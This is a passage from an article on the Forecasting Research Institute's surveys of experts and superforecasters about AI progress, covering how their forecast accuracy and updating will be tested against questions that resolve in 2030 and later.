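The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2026 the median forecasts for AI benchmarks were again low, and the institute thinks recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts still varied a lot, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro,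 a programming test, by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics. That would be a better test than the 2025 scoring, because climate technology wouldn't affect the results.

The panel can also show who changes their mind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the institute repeated a question from its first survey, in the summer of 2025. If the same people keep answering, researchers can see whether those who underestimated AI have corrected for it, and whether their estimates of the danger changed as well.

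More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the weight on the experts' forecast relative to the superforecasters' will become nine times as large. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' relative weight will rise by only about 9% (0.99 ÷ 0.91). Other questions cover the share of people in OECD countries in the labour force and the share of the US economy from software and information services. These will test the groups on Hanania's second prediction as well as his first.

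The Forecasting Research Institute intends to compare the accuracy of forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. This would show whether people who forecast well two years ahead also do well over eight and twenty-eight years. If they don't, there will be even less reason to expect a good short-range record to carry over to 2100.
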